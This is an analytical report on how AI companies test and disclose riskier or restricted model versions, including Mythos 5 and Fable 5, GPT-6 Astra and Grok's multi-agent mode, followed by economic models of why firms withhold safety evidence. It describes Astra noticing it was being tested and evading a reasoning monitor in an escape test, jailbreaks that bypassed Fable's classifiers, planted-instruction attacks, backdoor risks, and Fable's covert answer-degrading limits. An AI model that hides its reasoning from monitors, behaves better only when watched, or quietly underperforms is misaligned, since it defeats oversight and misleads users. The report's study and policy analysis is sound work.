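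OpenAI published less about Pro's cyber skills. On CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in web applications, both GPT-5.5 and its Pro mode scored slightly higher than earlier models. OpenAI didn't run Pro on its capture-the-flag exercises because GPT-5.5 had already reached the top of the scale. For the simulated networks, OpenAI reports results only for GPT-5.5. It completed 14 of the 15 scenarios, so Pro could have completed at most one more.

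Easy tests don't show whether more computation would let the model do something much harder. OpenAI tested this better by giving GPT-5.5 a large amount of computation, letting it follow many lines of investigation in parallel for days, and using automatic checks to confirm any real exploit. The targets were widely used, well-defended programs, including browsers. GPT-5.5 found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, the main obstacle was the model's judgement about which leads deserved more work, and breadth of search was less of a problem.

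This is better evidence about Pro's most dangerous cyber skills than a short test of Pro would have been, since the set-up probably used far more computation than a paying customer gets for one answer. In AISI's own cyber tests, however, GPT-5.5's performance was still rising when it reached the limit of 50 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt, so even heavy testing may not reveal the model's full ability.

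### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning effort

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI breaks down several test results by reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks before it answers. Results at high effort don't necessarily apply to a parallel mode, because a model at maximum effort may follow one long line of reasoning, while a parallel mode follows several and then chooses among them.

They do show that more computation can affect safety in several directions. At the highest effort settings, Astra was more likely to notice that it was being tested. Apollo Research found signs of this in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting it reported and 50.6% at the maximum. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Apollo didn't regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it was well aligned.

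In another test, OpenAI told Astra to escape from a restricted environment without alerting a monitor that could read only its written reasoning. The model evaded the monitor more often at lower effort settings, because reasoning for longer gave it more opportunities to let slip what it was doing. Testing only the most powerful setting would therefore have understated this problem.

Sometimes effort makes no difference to the score. Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

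### When is the base model a good substitute?

The best argument for proxy evaluation is that a Pro mode has the same weights, refusal training and classifiers as the model underneath. Users can also imitate a Pro mode by putting the same question to the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best answer, although they can't see the full reasoning that OpenAI's own selector may be using. If the ordinary model is safe even when a determined user does this, the official version shouldn't add much danger.

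But this only works if the developer tested the ordinary model with that kind of repetition. Otherwise, the published score understates what users can get from either configuration. Brundage and Mowshowitz make the stronger argument about capability, and OpenAI's biochemistry figures support it.

OpenAI's position is stronger on refusals but not conclusive, because the same weights can produce different refusal rates depending on how the final answer is selected. Suppose a model complies with a certain harmful request 1% of the time. Over ten independent attempts, the chance that it complies at least once is 9.6%. A selector that favors the most complete answer may pick the one harmful reply over nine refusals, while a vote would almost always pick a refusal.

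OpenAI already tests something similar from the attacker's side. In one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra passes only if it resists all *n* of the attacker's attempts. The security company Gray Swan measured how often instructions planted in web pages or files misled an agent at least once in 15 attempts. The rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such results are quite informative about a parallel mode, as long as the selector doesn't favour harmful answers.

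Testing is also expensive. A single accidental run on biology questions cost the two researchers $6,000, and developers repeat many tests dozens of times. A company like OpenAI can afford this, but it has limited time before a launch, and a full set of Pro results might duplicate most of what it already has. A reasonable compromise would be to retest capability wherever the ordinary model is near a threshold and run a smaller check on refusals. OpenAI's stated policy for GPT-5.5 is similar.

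### Grok 4.20 with one agent and with several

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) allows a rare direct comparison, because the company tested some safety behaviour in both of the model's modes. In single-agent mode one copy of the model answers, and in multi-agent mode several work together. A higher number is worse in every row below.

| What xAI measured | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
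| Complies with harmful requests in chat | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Complies after a jailbreak by the user | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Complies after a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changes its answer after a misleading hint | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Adapts its answer to the user's beliefs | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Error in its stated confidence | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Carries out malicious tasks as an agent | 0.30 | No result |
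| Follows instructions planted by an attacker | 0.33 | No result |
| Lies under pressure | 0.27 | No result |

Where xAI measured both modes, the differences in refusals were tiny. This is evidence that refusal results carry over from one mode to the other, at least for this model and for single requests in chat. But Grok's stated confidence was a worse guide to whether its answers were right when it used several agents.

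The missing results are more of a problem. In single-agent mode, Grok carried out 30% of the malicious tasks, and attackers' planted instructions worked 33% of the time. These were among the worst results on the card, and using several agents could matter most on these tests. One agent might pass a planted instruction on to the others, or another agent might notice it and stop. The single-agent results can't show which is more likely.

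xAI gives a reason for only one of the three gaps. The test for lying requires the tester to replace the system prompt, which would interfere with the instructions that each agent needs to do its part. This is a real difficulty, since a test designed for one model may not work on a group of them. The card has no such explanation for the other two.

xAI also ran its tests of dangerous capabilities on the single-agent mode alone, without safeguards. Grok completed 53% of the tasks on CyBench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, and the company concluded that it didn't substantially increase cyber risk. Capture-the-flag tasks have an answer that a computer can check, so they are a good place to expect an improvement from extra agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained eight points from several agents on a web research test. A gain of that size might not change xAI's conclusion, but the company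 could have measured it.

### One model, two scores on the same day

The software around a model can affect its performance more than any of these differences suggest. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can explore unfamiliar, game-like environments and work out their rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 3, 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information the model has available as it works.

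The 37-point gap shows that the same weights can have different levels of capability, though it doesn't measure the effect of parallel computation, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous skills. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies, but 99.9% is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools.

OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. When it released GPT-5.4 Pro, it also published that mode's scores on general capability tests, but the safety card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking. Customers could see how much better Pro was at ordinary tasks, but not whether it had improved by a similar amount at dangerous ones.

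## What is disclosed when only selected users get the less restricted version?

Anyone who pays for a Pro mode can measure what it does, but when a developer reserves its less restricted version for selected users, everyone else depends on what the company publishes and on the few testers it lets in.

### A leak, then a model for partners only

The public learned of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model by accident. Fortune (2026) reported on March 26 that the company had left a draft blog post about the model in a data store anyone could search. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the draft was among close to 3,000 exposed files and described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, called it the most capable it had built, and said some customers already had early access.

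So for a time, selected outsiders were using a model the public hadn't heard of. But the drafts suggest that Anthropic meant to announce it. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic called them early drafts of content it was considering for publication. Without the leak, the public would probably still have learned of the model, but later.

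In April, Anthropic announced that it was supplying Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. It published a 244-page system card and a separate assessment of the model's alignment risk, although most readers couldn't use the model. Because Mythos Preview had no public version, members of the public could not mistake its card for a description of a product they were using.

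### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released a model somewhat stronger than Mythos Preview, in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before this release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.

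Anthropic states in the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that the two models have the same weights. Fable has additional classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor), and the development of frontier language models. When a classifier for one of the first three areas flags a request in the Claude app, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. The fourth classifier didn't work this way at launch, which caused a dispute.

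According to Anthropic's launch post, fewer than 5% of sessions trigger a fallback, and in the rest Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos. The company admits it made the classifiers too broad in order to release the model sooner. In biology and chemistry, it sends most requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones.

The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cover more than two configurations. Glasswing partners get the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Selected biology researchers were to get it with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cyber safeguards still in place. Anthropic calls this second version Mythos 5 in one passage of the launch post and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another. In the system card's tests, "Mythos 5" usually means the model with no deployment safeguards, which may be less restricted than either group's version.

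Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, from selected users as well as the public, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

### What Anthropic reports about Mythos 5 without safeguards

Anthropic tested cyber skills only on Mythos 5, with safeguards off, and reports no separate scores for Fable. Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts in ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in attacking the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The Opus 4.8 column below is therefore a fair estimate of what the public gets.

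| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a full working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Share of ExploitBench's steps completed | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Finds a flaw in open-source software and can at least write to memory with it | 18.2% | 31.1% | 32.4% |
| Reproduces a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

The value of restricting access depends on the task. Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a known flaw, but in the Firefox test Mythos 5 wrote a full exploit ten times as often. These tests are easier than real attacks in some ways. The Firefox test, for example, left out the sandbox that normally contains a compromised browser process.

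AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, and the card includes its findings. The model took over a simulated company network in six of ten attempts but failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI judged that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

The biology results are more worrying and harder to interpret. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, but the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thinks that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

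The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which teams of two, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With only six teams, luck or individual skill could explain the ranking, but the amount of work saved is hard to dismiss. However, expert testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and tended to carry out plans despite flaws it had identified.

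Anthropic used the final Mythos 5 for the rice exercise, but much of its other biology testing used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. It didn't compare the two directly, but expected their relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. Anthropic was again testing a stand-in for the final model, though a fairly cautious one, since a helpful-only model should refuse less than any version Anthropic gives to researchers.

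The card also supports the view that Mythos keeps its refusal training. On a broad set of harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09% of the time and Fable 5 96.94%, a difference well within the margin of error. The extra classifiers evidently do little outside the areas they cover. The Firefox results show how much more dangerous Mythos 5 is than the public Fable 5, a difference that these two percentages don't capture.

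All of this describes the model before release, so it can't show what Glasswing partners later did with Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledges that it is much less able to monitor use at other organisations than inside the company.

### Why Fable 5 disappeared for two and a half weeks

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

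According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon method hadn't given access to any capability unique to Mythos.

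Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Some users regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, because the government had approved it for a set of US organisations on June 26. Controlling who uses a model is presumably easier when the developer has already vetted every customer.

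Nothing in this account suggests that the government acted because Anthropic had concealed something. At launch, the company had written that it was probably impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all forbidden tasks. It had also published AISI's finding that testers needed only a few hours to get Fable to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

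The suspension shows why disclosure about safeguards matters so much when two versions of a model share weights. A serious flaw in Fable's classifiers would give the public some of what Anthropic reserves for its partners. Outsiders therefore need to know how reliably the classifiers work, as well as what the model can do without them.

Some of the evidence that Fable resists jailbreaks is indirect. In the launch post, Anthropic cites more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks that produced no universal jailbreak. According to the card, about 1,000 hours came from a public competition in which people attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. A private competition on Fable itself had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Fable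 seems much harder to break than its predecessor, but the public competition supports this only if the safeguards tested there are as similar to Fable's as Anthropic believes.

After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to major models and their safeguards, notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks and send it threat reports before publication. The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The draft scale covers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on added capability. A shared scale might have narrowed the dispute between the company and the government, although they would still have had to agree on the score.

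### Limits that users couldn't see

In Fable's original system card, Anthropic said the model would give less effective help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models or designing AI chips. Unlike Fable's other restrictions, this one would be invisible to the user, and Fable would not fall back to another model.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic listed three possible methods: altering the user's prompt, using steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it produces an answer), and light fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters. With the third method, some of Fable's answers would have come from slightly different weights than Mythos's.

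Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is about three requests in every 10,000. For the organisations concerned, though, the effect could have been large. If they made up 0.1% of customers, sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, the limits would have touched

0.03% ÷ 0.1% = 30%

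of what they sent. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but the overall figure says little about how the limits would feel to a research group working in this area.

Anthropic imposed the limits because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it thought technical enforcement would work better against those most willing to break the rules. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the limits. People can probe visible safeguards to find their boundaries, so visible safeguards must be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release Fable sooner, with few harmless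 requests affected.

Objections began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would increase the imbalance of power by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities would slow scientific progress.

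The objection to secrecy is the easiest to accept. A researcher who gets a quietly weakened answer may trust it and waste weeks, whereas after a refusal they could have used another model. Hidden limits could also mislead outside evaluators, who might have recorded a low score for Fable's skill at AI research without knowing that a safeguard had caused it. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was within its rights to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology but treats the hidden limits as the damaging part.

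Announcing the limits also weakened Anthropic's argument for secrecy, because a rival developer could read the card and compare Fable's answers with another model's. The limits were most likely to surprise ordinary researchers who hadn't read the paragraph about them in a 319-page document.

Anthropic changed the policy about a day after the launch, telling Goldman that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and programmers would receive a reason for each refusal. This answered the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place, so Howard's objection still applied. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

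Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The changelog notes the change to the safeguards, and a section on model welfare keeps some discussion of the original version. But the main description now covers only the visible fallback, and the traffic estimate is gone. Readers who want the original wording have to rely on copies made by others.

In this case, Anthropic disclosed that a constraint existed but hid from users whether it was operating at any given time. It did not hide a riskier mode. Disclosure in the card was a poor substitute for an on-screen notice to someone relying on an answer.

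### How OpenAI divides access to Astra

OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. On September 1, it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High in its Preparedness Framework. It said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version it began to release on September 3 refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI also plans to offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, with further training and fewer limits.

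The companies' ratings are not a good way to compare Astra with Mythos. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 even though it put the model in the lower of its two cyber tiers. It reserves the upper tier for models that can run whole operations without human help and develop new methods of attack. Much of the difference between the Astra and Mythos labels could come from how each company defines its levels, so the labels alone don't show that Astra is far more dangerous.

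Both companies publish evidence about what their models can do with fewer safeguards, but they organise it differently. Anthropic's June card covers both forms of one model. Anthropic usually tests the less restricted form and draws conclusions about Fable, the public version, from those results, or from Opus 4.8 where the classifiers intervene. Using the less restricted form as a proxy is safer because any error is more likely to overstate what the public version can do. When OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as a proxy for GPT-5 Pro, an error would probably have understated what the stronger version could do.

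OpenAI's Astra card mainly covers the public model. OpenAI and AISI also tested Astra with some of its safeguards off, and those results help indicate what selected testers could do with the same weights and fewer limits. They are weaker evidence about GPT-6 Cyber because its extra training could have changed its skills and behaviour.

In biology, OpenAI's disclosure allows a more exact comparison than Anthropic's. OpenAI reports the refusal rates of Rosalind-6 and Astra on the same biological-risk questions, which show how far it loosened the limits for approved laboratories. Anthropic gives no such figure for the version it planned for researchers, because its comparison of harmless responses covers much more than biology. But Anthropic describes in detail how experts tried to use its model for dangerous work and where the model failed them, which is more useful for judging the risk than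 a refusal rate.

Anthropic continued to publish one card for both forms when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. A shared card helps people who use only the public model, because they learn that a less restricted form exists and can see what the safeguards hold back.

### Versions for governments

Much less is public about models that companies adapt for governments. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. It said that these models refuse less when working with classified information and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The announcement gave no test scores or refusal rates. The claim about testing could mean that Anthropic repeated every test on the government versions and got similar results, or only that it followed the same procedure.

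The June 2026 card for Fable and Mythos has no section on Claude Gov, but Anthropic discusses government use as a source of risk. A misaligned model could distort the information that reaches decision-makers or exploit weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because it found no sign that Mythos 5 has such goals and partly because governments tend to be cautious about new technology.

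The company is less sure about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary could plant by tampering with training data. It hasn't found a successful one, but it sees so little of how governments use its models that it can't easily build realistic tests, so it can't be confident of catching a backdoor before release. It also rates monitoring of government use as only a weak protection.

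Some of the missing evidence about government use may not exist, or only the customer may have it, which is a different problem from a company withholding results it has. Secrecy can be legitimate when a model handles classified work, and a national security agency may well test its models carefully, but the public can't tell whether anyone has tested a given version properly.

The table sets out what is public about each version. "Filters" here means classifiers.

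| Version | Users | Safeguards changed | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | No general release; access limits took the place of public safeguards | 244-page system card and a separate alignment risk assessment |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation and frontier model development | Refusal rates and attacks on the safeguards; cyber skill inferred from Opus 4.8 |
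| Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity | Glasswing partners | Cyber filters lifted | Cyber scores with safeguards off; AISI's tests of early versions |
| Claude Mythos 5 for biology | Selected researchers | Biology and chemistry filters lifted; cyber filters kept | Biology tests of the final model without safeguards and of a helpful-only snapshot |
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | Customers | Refuses advanced cyber requests | System card, including tests without system-level safeguards |
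| GPT-6 Astra with fuller cyber access | Small group of testers | Fewer cyber limits | Critical rating; AISI's tests with cyber classifiers off |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Vetted customers | Fewer cyber limits, plus further training | Critical rating; tests of Astra are only indirect evidence |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved laboratories | Refuses fewer biology questions | System card addendum; refusal rates comparable with Astra's |
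| Claude Gov | US national security customers | Refuses less with classified information | Anthropic's statement that it did the same safety testing; no scores in the announcement |

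## Why might a company keep a riskier mode quiet, or announce it?

Anthropic published a 244-page card on Mythos Preview, which few people could use, but no test scores when it announced Claude Gov. Outsiders mostly have to guess why it said more about one than the other. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI do not seem to have publicly explained why each kept a riskier mode quiet, so most of the possible reasons come from researchers, and a few are inferred from what companies stand to lose.

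### What a company could lose by speaking

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that disclosure can give away research strategy. If a company revealed how much computing power it gives the models it uses for its own AI research and similarly sensitive work, or which family such a model belongs to, rivals could work out its priorities or learn of a new training run long before the release. In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly sees a large competitive advantage in secrecy, because rivals might reverse-engineer a company's work from details in its documentation.

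Companies keep some strong tools to themselves. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, Google encourages its engineers to use an internal coding assistant trained on the company's own data. But a company can keep a model for itself without hiding it. The same article mentions an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition. The public knew about it in August 2025, although OpenAI didn't plan to release it for months.

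Disclosure might also lead rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues expect that if one company revealed a big shift of computing power towards internal work, others could feel they had to follow. They give no example of this happening, and they consider the overall risk of encouraging a race minimal.

The AI Frontiers article is more concerned with theft. A government that steals a public model is still months behind, so the internal model is a more valuable target. The article's examples of poor security include a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. These examples show that AI companies are vulnerable, but not that announcing a model makes theft more likely. Foreign intelligence services presumably already assume that the leading companies have better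 models than the ones they sell.

Details of safeguards are more sensitive than the existence of a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that attackers or a misaligned model could use descriptions of monitoring to avoid it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's limits on AI development, but that reason doesn't justify hiding a mode with fewer restrictions.

A company may also fear regulators. Charnock and colleagues argue that it could attract scrutiny by revealing that its models work with little human oversight. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how much government attention can hurt a company, although a jailbreak triggered it, not anything Anthropic had published. Companies may also fear lawsuits, though this is an inference. Someone harmed by a mode could use the developer's own warnings about it as evidence. But keeping quiet could look worse if a court saw internal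 documents showing that the company knew of the danger.

Companies may stay silent to avoid requests for access, though this too is an inference. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations beyond the eleven it named as partners, and planned an application process for security professionals affected by its restrictions. A company has to assess applicants, and those it turns away may complain. But most companies would welcome the demand, so this seems a weak reason unless computing power is very short.

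The most serious reason to keep a riskier mode quiet is probably that disclosure could expose weak internal practice. Charnock and colleagues think developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests if the results show that their safeguards are inadequate. They also warn that pressure to publish could lead a company to examine itself less closely so that it has nothing unfavourable to report. A company would rather not publish a failure like OpenAI's failure to act on the signals it saw in May 2026, which became public only after the attack on Hugging Face. Embarrassment may not have caused the delay, since OpenAI says the responsible leaders hadn't understood what the signals meant.

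A company may sometimes keep a riskier mode quiet simply because of the work involved in documenting it. Robusto told Tech Brew that documenting every update takes a lot of time and resources, and that the pace of progress makes it hard to keep up. His group examined seven models from five companies against 21 measures of transparency, and found that disclosure tended to get worse as companies released models more gradually, a pattern it called "documentation drift".

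These reasons don't apply equally to every mode. OpenAI advertises its Pro modes, so it can't be trying to hide them from rivals. The cost of testing or an awkward result would better explain their missing safety scores. Strategy and security are more plausible motives for keeping an internal research model quiet, but a company could cite either when its real concern was embarrassment, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

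### Why silence should unravel

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows how good a product is, the buyer doesn't, and the seller can choose whether to provide evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both concluded that under certain conditions the seller reveals everything.

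In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one, and he can be vague, but he can't lie. The buyer knows the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and so assumes that anything he leaves out is bad news.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Let *v* be the safety of a company's riskier mode on a scale from 0 to 1, with companies spread evenly along the scale. Each company knows its own *v* and wants outsiders to think it is high. Outsiders believe published results and assume that a silent company has the average *v* of all silent companies.

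Suppose only companies above 0.8 publish. The silent ones then average 0.4, so every company between 0.4 and 0.8 would look better if it published too. Once they do, the remaining silent companies average 0.2, and those between 0.2 and 0.4 have the same reason to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

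Milgrom's result depends on strong assumptions, as he acknowledged. Publishing has to be free, and outsiders must be able to verify both what a company reports and its claim to have reported everything. In a second version of his model, the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the unreported items are no better than the worst one reported. This version is closer to a launch announcement for a model whose system card runs to hundreds of pages.

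### When speaking has a cost

Verrecchia (1983) studied costly disclosure. The cost might be the expense of producing and checking the evidence, or the value of what rivals learn from it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents a version of the model in which a company discloses only if the benefit covers the cost.

Let *T* be the value of *v* at which a company is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, it gets *T* − *c*. If it stays silent, outsiders give it the average of all companies below *T*, which is *T*/2 when companies are spread evenly. So

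*T* − *c* = *T*/2

and therefore

*T* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure, *c* | Companies that stay silent | What outsiders assume about a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 (20%) | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Those below 0.6 (60%) | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

A company with nothing shameful to hide may stay silent because of a modest cost of publishing. A company with a *v* of 0.55 is safer than average, but if *c* is 0.3, publishing leaves it with 0.25 after the cost, while silence gives it 0.3. It therefore stays silent, even though outsiders think it much less safe than it is.

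When disclosure has a fixed cost, companies also disclose more if their information is more precise, according to a later result of Verrecchia's summarised in *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001). Withholding precise information harms a company more because outsiders would have relied on it more. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often imprecise. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, beat the expert baseline on one laboratory test by a single question. Such results would change outsiders' minds less than decisive ones, so a company loses less by withholding them.

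### When a company might have nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers withhold information rivals couldn't use because outsiders can't tell whether they have any. A company with a bad result can then pass for one with no result, and a company with no result can't prove that it has none.

Let *p* be the share of companies that don't know their own *v*. The uninformed companies average 0.5 and always stay silent, which raises the average for everyone who stays silent. An informed company speaks only if its *v* is above that average. With companies spread evenly, the threshold works out as

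*T* = √*p* / (1 + √*p*)

| Companies that know their own *v* | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |

Even if only one company in ten has not tested its model, companies whose test results fall in roughly the bottom quarter can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that haven't tested. Widespread failure to test therefore makes it easier for companies with bad results to withhold them.

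It is less obvious whether a company should avoid testing for this reason. In Dye's model, companies are informed by chance, but a real company can choose whether to test. Suppose half of all companies are informed, so that a company that stays silent is valued at 0.41. A company that can test in secret and withhold a bad result is never valued at less than 0.41 and averages about 0.59, so it has an incentive to test as long as the test isn't too expensive.

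The incentive to test is much weaker when the company can't hide a bad result, perhaps because the law would require it to publish or because staff might leak. Testing then gives an average score of 0.5, only slightly better than the 0.41 it gets without testing, and the company risks a far worse score. It might decide not to test because the cost outweighs the small gain, or because it suspects the result will be poor. It could then truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. Charnock and colleagues fear this behaviour, which means that a duty to publish results could backfire unless there is also a duty to test.

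GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro fit Dye's model fairly well, because outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had unpublished safety results for them. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for silence when a company's own staff use the model every day. Smith makes the same distinction for ordinary companies, and he thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence when managers clearly have the information.

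### Several audiences at once

All these models have one audience that wants *v* to be high. An AI company has investors, customers, rivals, regulators and possible attackers, who react differently to the same news. A riskier mode may also be more capable and less safe than the public version, so a single number can't show how each audience would judge it.

Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer (1990) that is closer to the case of a riskier mode. In it, good news makes someone else more likely to take an action that harms the company, so the company may disclose only moderate values.

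Suppose, as a rough example, that investors value a mode by its capability, from 0 to 1, and that a company publishing evidence of a capability of 0.7 or more faces restrictions from a regulator that harm it by 0.6 on the same scale. The companies with the most capable modes then keep quiet because they would lose more from the restrictions than they would gain from investors. Those with the least capable modes also keep quiet because they have little capability to show. If capabilities are spread evenly, only companies between about 0.47 and 0.7 publish. The example assumes that the regulator acts only on what companies publish, so it would fail if regulators could inspect models or punish silence.

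Verrecchia's model assumes that every company pays the same cost to disclose, an assumption that Smith notes economists commonly criticise. It seems particularly doubtful for AI, because a detailed account of a very capable model could be worth far more to rivals and attackers than an account of a mediocre one. If so, the cost is highest for the modes that the public has the most reason to know about.

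Economists also disagree about how rivals respond to good news. Smith distinguishes news that helps only one company, which may lead competitors to produce less, from news that the whole market is promising, which draws them in. He suggests that major technological progress may belong in the first group. Charnock and colleagues think rivals could speed up if they learned that a company had shifted computing power towards internal work, which would look more like the second. An advance that rivals can't copy might discourage them, but they may try harder if they learn only that something is possible.

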